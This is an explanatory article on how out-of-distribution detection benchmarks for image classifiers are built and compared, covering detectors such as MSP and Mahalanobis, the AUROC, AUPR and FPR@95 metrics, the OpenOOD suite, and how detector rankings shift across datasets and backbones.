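# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection: how to design them and how researchers could agree on them

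## What does an out-of-distribution detection benchmark measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. Much of the research concerns image classifiers. For each image, a detector decides whether to accept the classifier's answer. If it rejects the image, the surrounding system can call in a person, move to a safe state or give no answer (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

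An out-of-distribution (OOD) detection benchmark is the set of data, rules and metrics that researchers use to compare OOD detectors. It measures how well a detector separates in-distribution (ID) images, which belong to the classes and kind of data that the model was trained on, from a chosen collection of OOD images. Most of the problems in this field come from how that collection is chosen.

### Why a classifier needs a separate score

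An image classifier has a fixed list of labels. Developers train it on examples of those labels and usually test it on more examples of the same labels. This assumes that every input belongs to one of the labels, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs, for example, works as though only cats and dogs existed. Users soon break this assumption. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier then labels the selfie as a dish.

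The arithmetic of the last layer leaves it no alternative. For each of its K labels the network computes a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known labels, whatever the image shows. They depend only on the differences between the logits. If a cat-and-dog network computes logits of 5 and 1, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 98%. Logits of 1 and −3 also give 98%, because the difference is the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

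An obvious fix is to train the network to recognise OOD images as well. That requires examples of them, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that a network trained against one OOD dataset will probably do very well on that dataset and fail on others. Most detectors therefore leave the classifier as it is and compute a score from it afterwards, which makes them post-hoc detectors. The usual rule, in the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, give it, compares a score S(x) with a threshold λ:

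reject x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ; accept x as ID if S(x) < λ

A higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD, though some papers flip the sign. The score ranks the images, and the detector rejects those above a threshold λ. Lowering λ catches more unknown images but also rejects more familiar ones.

### Two detectors

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw that the top probability is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms, but that it still tends to be lower for OOD images than for ID images that the network classifies correctly. A tendency is enough for a ranking. With the sign turned so that high means OOD, the score is

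S(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x)

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no extra training or data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces both the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets as OOD test sets to the paper that introduced MSP. Ten years after that paper, MSP is still the standard baseline, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many newer detectors do not consistently beat it.

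The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looks one step earlier in the network. Just before the logits, the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its feature vector f(x). The method takes the ID training images and averages the feature vectors of each class k to get a class mean μₖ. It then computes one covariance matrix C, shared by all classes, which records how far and in which directions features usually scatter around their class mean:

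C = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μₖ)(f(xᵢ) − μₖ)ᵀ

Here N is the number of training images, and the inner sum runs over the images of class k. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that scatter:

S(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The two scores can disagree about which image is more suspicious. Suppose there is a single feature, and two equally common classes have means 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 2. An image with feature value 5 is halfway between them, so its top probability is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes, and its Mahalanobis score is (5/2)² = 6.25. An image with feature value 25 has a Mahalanobis score of (15/2)² = 56.25, but a classifier that fits these two classes gives the nearer one a probability of almost exactly 100%, because 25 is so far from the boundary at 5. MSP therefore ranks the first image as more suspicious,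 while Mahalanobis ranks the second as more suspicious. Lee and colleagues argued for working with features because softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 by hand

Accuracy is a bad way to grade a detector. If a test has 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, a detector that labels every image ID is right 80% of the time but detects no OOD images. Researchers use three other metrics. The example below uses invented scores for a test of that size to show how they work. Each score is 100 minus the top softmax probability in per cent, so a high score again means OOD.

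| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24, 28, 33, 39, 46, 70 |
| 5 OOD | 20, 35, 50, 62, 81 |

AUROC is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as λ moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write it with ties counted as half:

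AUROC = P(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ P(S_OOD = S_ID)

We can compute the AUROC by hand by counting, for each OOD image, the ID images that score lower. The OOD image with a score of 20 scores higher than 13 ID images, the one with 35 scores higher than 17, those with 50 and 62 score higher than 19 each, and the one with 81 scores higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 88 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%. Random scores would give 50%.

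FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, fixes a threshold. As Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, define it, it is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it correctly accepts 95% of the ID images. Here 95% means 19 of 20, so the strictest suitable threshold lies just above 46 and sacrifices only the ID image at 70. Two of the five OOD images, at 20 and 35, slip under it. FPR@95 is 40%, and lower is better. (Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so the same name stands for a different quantity in their tables.)

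If one ID score rises from 46 to 65, the OOD images at 50 and 62 each lose one comparison, so AUROC falls from 88% to 86%. But the threshold must rise above 65 to keep 19 ID images, so four of the five OOD images are now accepted as ID and FPR@95 doubles to 80%. FPR@95 changes more because it depends heavily on the few ID images with the highest scores, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on how common OOD images are. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. With the original scores and λ = 47, the detector flags four images, three of them OOD, so precision is 75% and recall is 60%. If we duplicate every ID image, AUROC and FPR@95 don't change, but there are now two false alarms and precision drops to 60%. A detector that guesses has an AUPR roughly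 equal to the share of positives in the test, so Hendrycks and Gimpel printed that base value next to each result. When they tested a classifier of film reviews against product reviews, 11% of the texts were OOD. AUROC was 95%, and AUPR with OOD as the positive class was 60%.

Real results show the same gap between metrics. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and tested it against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. MSP reached an AUROC of 89.9% and the plain Mahalanobis score reached 93.9%. The FPR@95, calculated from their reported results, was 67.5% for MSP and 45.5% for Mahalanobis. At this threshold, MSP misclassified about two in three house numbers as in-distribution, despite its AUROC of nearly 90%.

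### The parts of a benchmark

Whether Mahalanobis beats MSP can depend on the backbone, the trained network whose outputs or features the detector reads. *CORE* (2026) has results for both detectors on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, averaged over the same eight OOD datasets. With a ResNet-18, a common small image network, MSP reaches 78.2% AUROC and Mahalanobis 66.3%. With a wide residual network, MSP reaches 74.4% and Mahalanobis 77.5%. Because changing the backbone can reverse the ranking, the backbone has to count as part of the benchmark.

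Newer variants of the Mahalanobis score first scale every feature vector to length one, as Lee and Kang (2026) do in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight backbones, and such variants ranked first on six of them, though only marginally ahead of the runner-up.

The table illustrates the other parts with the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which belongs to OpenOOD, a widely used suite.

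| Part | Purpose | CIFAR-10 example |
|---|---|---|
| ID training data | Training the backbone; supplying class means and similar statistics | 50,000 images |
| ID test data | Images that the detector should accept | 9,000 images |
| OOD test sets | Images that the detector should reject | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (objects); MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365 (scenes) |
| Validation data | Choosing the detector's settings | 1,000 ID images; 1,000 OOD images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes absent from the test |
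| OOD training data (optional) | Methods that train on outliers | Images from 597 ImageNet classes that do not overlap with the OOD test classes |
| Backbone | Outputs and features for the detector to read | ResNet-18, three training runs |
| Metrics | Grading the scores | AUROC, AUPR, FPR@95 |
| Combining rule | Turning many results into few | Mean over the datasets in each of two groups |

The choice of OOD validation data affects what a benchmark measures. Many detectors have a setting or two to adjust, such as a temperature that flattens the softmax probabilities, and in earlier papers, researchers chose the values that worked best on the test images. Zhang and colleagues say this produces overoptimistic results. As Lee and Kang point out, a detector in use receives OOD data from sources it was not fitted to, so a benchmark that lets a detector adapt to the test sources measures performance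 on an easier task than the real one.

The overall score also depends on how the benchmark combines results from different datasets. Averaging the scores for each dataset gives a set of 1,000 images the same weight as one of 50,000, whereas pooling all the images would let the larger set dominate.

### Near and far

The two groups in the table are called near-OOD and far-OOD, and they are based on the distinction between semantic shift and covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as a new class of object. Covariate shift is a change in how a known class looks, such as a blurred photo of a dog or a drawing of one. Image benchmarks mostly test for semantic shift, and researchers disagree about how a detector should treat images with only covariate shift.

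*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, builds its near-OOD sets from data with only semantic shift and its far-OOD sets from data that also have an obvious covariate shift. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. Both come from the same larger collection of tiny images, so they share a format and style, and some of their classes are similar. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the "truck" class in CIFAR-10 contains vehicles much like those under "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100, and that many CIFAR-10 "automobiles" are vans, which are labelled "bus" in CIFAR-100. SVHN is far-OOD because its house numbers differ from objects such as birds and trucks in both content and texture.

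The near group can be only slightly harder than the far group, or even easier. Zhang and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, MSP has an average AUROC of 88.0% on the near group, which includes CIFAR-100, and 90.7% on the far group, which includes SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MSP averages 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

The labels "near" and "far" describe the images, and a given detector's performance may not match them. Nearness is also a matter of degree. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measured distances between datasets with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and placed SVHN in a middle group for CIFAR-10, closer than textures and scenes. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k are too varied to split cleanly by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its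 OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

### No natural distribution of "everything else"

In ordinary classification, the test images are a sample from the same source as the training images, so test accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on further images from that source. In OOD detection, the ID test images are also such a sample, but the OOD images have to represent everything else, and the set of unknown classes has no bounds. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who assembled an OOD test set of 64 classes for ImageNet-1k, acknowledge that they did not choose the classes at random, because there is no way to sample randomly from the concepts that might turn up.

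The choice matters because a detector that is good against one kind of OOD data may not be good against others. Fang and colleagues studied this problem theoretically for algorithms that see only ID training data. They call OOD detection learnable if the algorithm's expected AUROC approaches the best attainable one as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some family. They prove that detection is not learnable if the family contains all pairs, including those where ID and OOD data overlap. Even without overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the space of possible inputs is finite. Detection can be learnable under narrower conditions, such as when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both label and style, which is roughly the far-OOD case. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend designing different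 detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work universally.

An AUROC therefore depends on both the detector and a pair of distributions, and the benchmark's designers choose the OOD distribution. Using one network trained on handwritten digits and one score, MSP, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 85% against letters in printed typefaces, 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets and 99% against uniform noise. In the toy test, a designer who preferred easier OOD images might leave out the two with scores of 20 and 35. AUROC would then rise from 88% to 97% and FPR@95 would fall from 40% to zero, with no change to the detector.

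Averaging over many OOD datasets makes a result depend less on any one of them, but the result still depends on which datasets the designers chose. Rozumnyi and colleagues observe that designers typically define or collect OOD images ad hoc, often starting from an arbitrary set of labels. The average also doesn't show what share of the images a system receives in use will be OOD, and Fang and colleagues treat that share as unknown.

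## Which benchmarks do researchers use, and does the choice change the ranking?

Most OOD benchmarks reuse public datasets, and researchers have never settled on the same ones. OpenOOD is the closest thing to a standard, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use other suites or their own combinations. The choice changes which detector ranks first. In OpenOOD's results, the best post-hoc detector on the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 ranks 15th of 19 on the near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

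### Early pairs of datasets

The simplest benchmark is a pair of datasets, one ID and one OOD. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) give two conventional examples: MNIST (handwritten digits) against Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They call the choice of pairs relatively arbitrary and see no guarantee that good results on them carry over to real use.

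Some of these pairs are now too easy to be informative. In results cited by Mukhoti and colleagues, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reaches an AUROC of about 96% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and over 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. *OpenOOD* points out that a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% on a benchmark like that has little value.

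Other early OOD sets, such as LSUN-R and TIN-R, were easy because researchers shrank images of scenes and objects to the size of CIFAR images, which left visible artefacts. A detector can pick up these artefacts and ignore what the image shows.

Researchers nevertheless still use these pairs. In 2026, Valdenegro-Toro listed MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 as common combinations for basic research.

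### The MOS suite and the Semantic Shift Benchmark

In 2021 Rui Huang and Yixuan Li published MOS, a detection method for classifiers with very many classes. Their test suite, which has stayed in use longer than the method, uses ImageNet-1K as ID data and takes OOD images from four sources: iNaturalist (living species), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures (surface patterns). Zhang and colleagues credit the MOS paper with the first use of iNaturalist and Textures as OOD benchmarks and say that both became popular for testing ImageNet models. In their tests on ImageNet-1K, the MOS method scores below plain MSP, with a near-OOD AUROC of 72.9% against 76.0%.

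The MOS suite has ImageNet's scale, but most of its OOD images are far from the ID classes. OpenOOD puts iNaturalist and Textures in its far group for ImageNet, and it treats Places as far-OOD for CIFAR. A paper that reports only the MOS suite therefore gives little evidence about near-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues say that most OOD datasets in the literature would also count as far-OOD by their grouping.

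Benchmarks for open-set recognition, the related task of rejecting unknown classes, usually split one dataset by class. In CIFAR-6/4, for instance, researchers train a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as unknowns. Known and unknown images come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different camera or style. But the task becomes very small, and the network has to be trained on a non-standard fraction of the dataset, so Zhang and colleagues consider such benchmarks less representative of real use.

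The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Sagar Vaze and colleagues introduced for open-set recognition in 2022, includes a large-scale test set for ImageNet-1K. It keeps all 1,000 ID classes and takes unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. The difficult part, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images in 980 classes. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, attribute its difficulty to the small differences between its classes and the ID classes.

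### OpenOOD

OpenOOD started as an attempt to run methods from several neighbouring fields on the same code and data. Its developers had noticed that some papers report results only on the datasets where their method does well. Papers that use the same datasets may also prepare the images differently, which makes a fair comparison harder. Version 1 came out in 2022 with nine benchmarks and 35 methods. Four benchmarks were for OOD detection, with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as ID data. Four came from open-set recognition, and one came from anomaly detection, which here means finding defects in photographs of industrial products.

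Version 1.5 followed in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published the full paper in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* in October 2024. It focuses on OOD detection for image classifiers and covers 40 methods. It includes four standard benchmarks and two full-spectrum ones, in which the detector must also accept covariate-shifted images of known classes.

| Benchmark | Images to accept | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
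|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 CIFAR-100 test images | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | Test images from 200 ImageNet-1K classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 45,000 ImageNet validation images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
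| ImageNet-200, full-spectrum | As for ImageNet-200, plus shifted images of the same 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K, full-spectrum | As for ImageNet-1K, plus shifted images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

NINCO is the 64-class OOD set that Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled for ImageNet-1K, and OpenImage-O is selected from the large photo collection Open Images. The shifted images come from three sources. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and OpenOOD samples 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes in other styles. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs of the ImageNet classes.

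ImageNet-200 exists to save computing time. It has the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R and shares its OOD sets with ImageNet-1K, so researchers can see what happens to a detector when the number of classes grows from 200 to 1,000.

#### How datasets become near or far

Version 1.5 still sorts the CIFAR sets by what the images show, but it sorts the ImageNet sets by measured difficulty. The change moved datasets between groups. Version 1 had counted only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet, and had iNaturalist and OpenImage-O on the near side. Version 1.5 has both in the far group. Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 table of near and far datasets still has iNaturalist as near-OOD for ImageNet, so "near-OOD on ImageNet" can mean different things in two current works. (His table also includes Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes are all among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.)

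Sorting by difficulty is also somewhat circular. On ImageNet-1K, all 19 post-hoc detectors in Zhang and colleagues' results have a higher AUROC on the far group than on the near group, which isn't surprising because the groups were based on detector performance. On CIFAR-100, where the groups were based on meaning, MSP and at least six other detectors do worse on the far group than on the near group.

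Difficulty can also be measured separately for each system, as Ido Galil and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, their method uses a given classifier and detector to score images from ImageNet-21K, sorts the images into groups from easy to hard, and plots AUROC against difficulty. Zhang and colleagues object that scoring nearly all of ImageNet-21K takes very long, and that two detectors would get different images in their "hardest" group, so it is unclear what comparing them means. OpenOOD's fixed groups avoid this, but they reflect what was difficult for the detectors that existed when the developers sorted the datasets.

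#### Evaluator, leaderboard and adoption

Version 1.5 includes an evaluator that makes the benchmark easy to run. A researcher supplies a network, the name of the ID dataset and a detector, and the evaluator downloads the OOD sets and returns the metrics. The developers also published the trained networks they used, including three training runs each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, so that others can test new detectors on the same backbones.

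OpenOOD's leaderboard site, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has a separate ranking for each of the six benchmarks. Researchers submit results by opening an issue in the project's GitHub repository. By June 2026 the repository had 1,050 stars and 178 forks, and it listed more than 60 methods. The citation database Scopus has recorded at least 150 citations of the OpenOOD version 1 paper.

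OpenOOD's main rival is PyTorch-OOD, a Python library that Konstantin Kirchheim and colleagues released in 2022. Zhang and colleagues, who prefer their own OpenOOD, say that in May 2023 PyTorch-OOD had 19 methods to OpenOOD's 40 and still included LSUN-R and TIN-R. They say it also treated covariate-shifted images of known classes as OOD, so a detector got credit for rejecting a drawing of a dog even if dogs were a known class. They also criticize ImageNet-O because its makers chose images to fool one particular network with the MSP detector, which biases comparisons against MSP. The criticism is fair, but OpenOOD version 1 had used ImageNet-O as well.

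### Did researchers adopt a common suite?

For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the datasets used in more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They found no consistent pattern. Papers with the same ID dataset paired it with different OOD datasets, and several used data with known problems. Open-set recognition papers were more consistent, but the benchmarks they shared were small. Zhang and colleagues say the "chaos" continued after version 1 came out, but version 1 was still new at the time, and the survey doesn't cover what happened after version 1.5.

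Five more recent papers give some idea. They are a handful of examples, too few to estimate how common each suite is.

Two of them use OpenOOD. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Its AUROCs for five older detectors, including MSP and Mahalanobis, match the far-OOD figures of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places on all three benchmarks. A shared suite like this lets researchers add a new method to an existing table. Dai and colleagues use OpenOOD's near, far and full-spectrum sets for ImageNet-1K. For further analysis they use ImageNet-200, which they describe as the first 200 classes of ImageNet-1K. OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 has the classes of ImageNet-R, so if that description is accurate, they used a different benchmark with the same name.

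Two other papers use the four OOD datasets of the MOS suite. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls its benchmarks standard and uses ImageNet-1K and a 100-class subset of it as ID data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) replaces ImageNet with narrow ID datasets, such as 200 species of birds or a collection of car models, which makes the task extremely easy. With cars as ID data, the new method and the older one it competes with both have an average AUROC of 99.96% or 99.97%, too close to 100% to show that either is better.

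The fifth paper, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), follows no single suite. Liang, Hou and colleagues test on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. They also use two subsets of ImageNet, with 10 and 20 classes, each as OOD data for the other.

So OpenOOD has gained users without displacing the alternatives. Researchers also use parts of it separately. For example, Lee and Kang mention papers that choose detector settings on OpenOOD's validation images. OpenOOD mainly serves ordinary image classifiers, so researchers working on newer kinds of model have extended it or used other frameworks. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes an extension, OpenOOD-VLM, for detectors based on vision-language models such as CLIP. It also mentions that researchers have used a separate framework, Dassl, to build several methods that fine-tune such models.

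Zhang and colleagues planned a version 2 of *OpenOOD* that would add object detection, image segmentation and text. It had not appeared by June 2026, when the repository still listed version 1.5, from June 2023, as the latest release. The repository's introductory page contained a call for help building version 2, but the developers had hidden it.

### The same detectors on different data

The choice of suite matters because suites don't all rank detectors in the same order. *SABRE* (2026) describes a recurring assumption in the field that a detector's effectiveness on a benchmark is a stable property users can rely on in deployment. Two large comparisons count against that assumption. Both held training and tuning constant, so sloppy protocols can't explain their results.

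Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, Mahalanobis and ODIN. ODIN is a refinement of MSP with two changes. It makes a small adjustment to the image, which turns x into x̂, and it divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

S(x) = −maxₖ exp(zₖ(x̂)/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x̂)/T)

They used three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and seven OOD datasets. After they removed pairs with overlapping classes, 16 pairs remained. They trained a ResNet-34 on each ID dataset, gave the detectors no OOD data for tuning and counted how often one detector had a higher AUROC than another. Then they repeated the experiment with a tenth of the ID training data.

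| Comparison | Wins with full training data | Wins with a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

With the full training data, Mahalanobis usually ranks first, ODIN second and MSP third. There are exceptions, so a paper with two or three well-chosen pairs could still show almost any result. With a tenth of the data, ODIN ranks first, MSP second and Mahalanobis third. Averaging over more OOD datasets would not have revealed this change, because both columns use the same OOD datasets.

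Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score. A ResNet-34 represents an image with 512 features, so the matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries to estimate, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. They also tested a distance-based score without that matrix, the average squared distance between the new image and a set of training images from each class. Mahalanobis beat this simpler score on 12 of 16 pairs with the full data but on only 6 with a tenth of it. That supports their explanation, although the smaller training set also produces a weaker network, which may affect the detectors differently. The reversal persisted when they tuned the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis on OOD data, with Mahalanobis winning 11 of 16 pairs with the full data and 6 with a tenth.

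They also built two artificial datasets to show that neither approach can always be best. Each has two ID classes in a plane, which both a linear classifier and a distance-based classifier separate perfectly. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the decision boundary. The network assigns them very high confidence, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score reaches 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to a few unusual ID points. There, MSP reaches 100% and the distance score falls to 32.5%.

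Zhang and colleagues found the same inconsistency with far more detectors. These are AUROCs from their main results, near-OOD first and far-OOD second, for five detectors and a baseline:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| TempScale | 88.09 / 90.97 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 77.14 / 87.56 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
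| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

TempScale is MSP with a temperature. KNN measures how far an image's features are from the nearest training images. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how poorly the features fit the space the training features occupy. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits, and ASH deletes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

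The near-OOD ranking of post-hoc detectors changes between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. KNN falls from first of 20 to 15th of 19, while ASH rises from 16th to first. On CIFAR-10, KNN beats ASH by about 15 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats KNN by 7 points on near-OOD data and by more than 5 on far-OOD data.

The choice of benchmark affects the whole ranking, not just these two cases. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. We calculated it from Zhang and colleagues' results for the 19 post-hoc detectors with scores on every benchmark. The correlation between the near-OOD rankings is only about 0.28 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, but about 0.83 for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Researchers who want to predict ImageNet-1K results with less compute should therefore use ImageNet-200 rather than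 CIFAR-10. We can't tell from these figures which difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K is responsible, because they differ in ID classes, image size, OOD sets and backbone.

The choice between near and far data changes the ranking even when everything else stays the same. On ImageNet-1K, TempScale beats ViM by 5 points on the near group, but ViM beats TempScale by 5 points on the far group. The rank correlation between the two groups is about 0.42. Zhang and colleagues observe that near-OOD and far-OOD results rise roughly together. This is true at the extremes, where ASH and ReAct come first and second on both groups and the same four detectors are at the bottom, but the order in between changes a lot. In a paper that tests only on the far-type images of the MOS suite, ViM would look clearly better than TempScale.

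Results for methods that change how the network is trained also depend on the benchmark. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training, improves on MSP's near-OOD result by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 but is 1.4 points worse than MSP on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues found that, in general, training methods did best on the CIFAR benchmarks and post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K.

They suggest that no detector performs best everywhere partly because current methods are evaluated inconsistently. That can explain why papers disagree with one another, but not much of the disagreement within the researchers' own results, since they ran all the detectors under one protocol.

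### The same data with different backbones

ASH and ReAct are the two best post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K when the backbone is a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T, and both detectors became much worse. RMDS, a version of Mahalanobis that also accounts for how unusual an image is for the training data as a whole, did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear advantage for the transformers in OOD detection, though they had expected one because the transformers classify ID images more accurately (about 81%, against 76% for the ResNet). They suspect this is because most post-hoc detectors were designed for networks like ResNets.

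In Mukhoti and colleagues' results, the ranking of two detection methods reverses between types of network. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, they compared Mahalanobis with softmax entropy, a relative of MSP that is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC on all six convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets), while entropy had the higher AUROC on all four vision transformers. On a wide residual network, Mahalanobis scored 98.7% and entropy 91.0%. On ViT-B-16, Mahalanobis scored 96.7% and entropy 99.7%. The type of network may not be the whole cause, because the transformers had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The reversal also depends on the OOD dataset, since Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC on all ten networks when CIFAR-100 was the OOD data.

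The way a network was trained can change the ranking of detectors even if its architecture stays the same. With a normally trained ResNet-50, ASH is 0.8 points ahead of ReAct on the near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K. With AugMix, a training method that mixes distorted copies of each image, ASH's lead grows to 2.2 points. With PixMix, a similar method, ReAct is ahead by 0.2 points. That last difference is too small to mean much, particularly as the ImageNet-1K results come from single training runs, but a paper that ranked detectors by their averages would still place ReAct above ASH.

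A more recent test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, which used a new OOD set for ImageNet-1K, points in the same direction. The best detectors were mostly variants of Mahalanobis, and the weakest group was methods that reshape a network's activations or weights, such as ASH and ReAct. Both the OOD images and most of the backbones differ from OpenOOD's, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the change in ranking. Still, OpenOOD's ResNet-50 results would have been a poor basis for choosing ASH for this test.

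### Why one study found stable rankings

Mukhoti and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proposed generating near-OOD images artificially and found that the performance ranking on these images was broadly the same as on conventional benchmarks.

Their generator is a neural network that learns to produce images with two properties. The images should look similar to the ID data, and they should not belong to any ID class. For the second property, the researchers use a group of classifiers and measure how much they disagree:

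disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is entropy. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is split evenly between the two classes, so the disagreement is high. If both classifiers are equally unsure between cat and dog, the two terms cancel and the disagreement is zero. High disagreement suggests that the image shows something the classifiers weren't trained on.

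The generated images were harder to detect than the conventional ones. On ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested four vision transformers with the entropy score. The AUROCs ranged from 84.9% to 91.4% on ImageNet-O and from 77.0% to 84.7% on the generated images. The four networks ranked in the same order on both.

Mukhoti and colleagues mainly compared networks, so their finding contradicts the other studies less than it seems to. Tajwar and colleagues kept the network architecture the same and compared detectors, as Zhang and colleagues did in most of their tests. The order of the detectors does change in Mukhoti and colleagues' results, as the entropy and Mahalanobis scores show.

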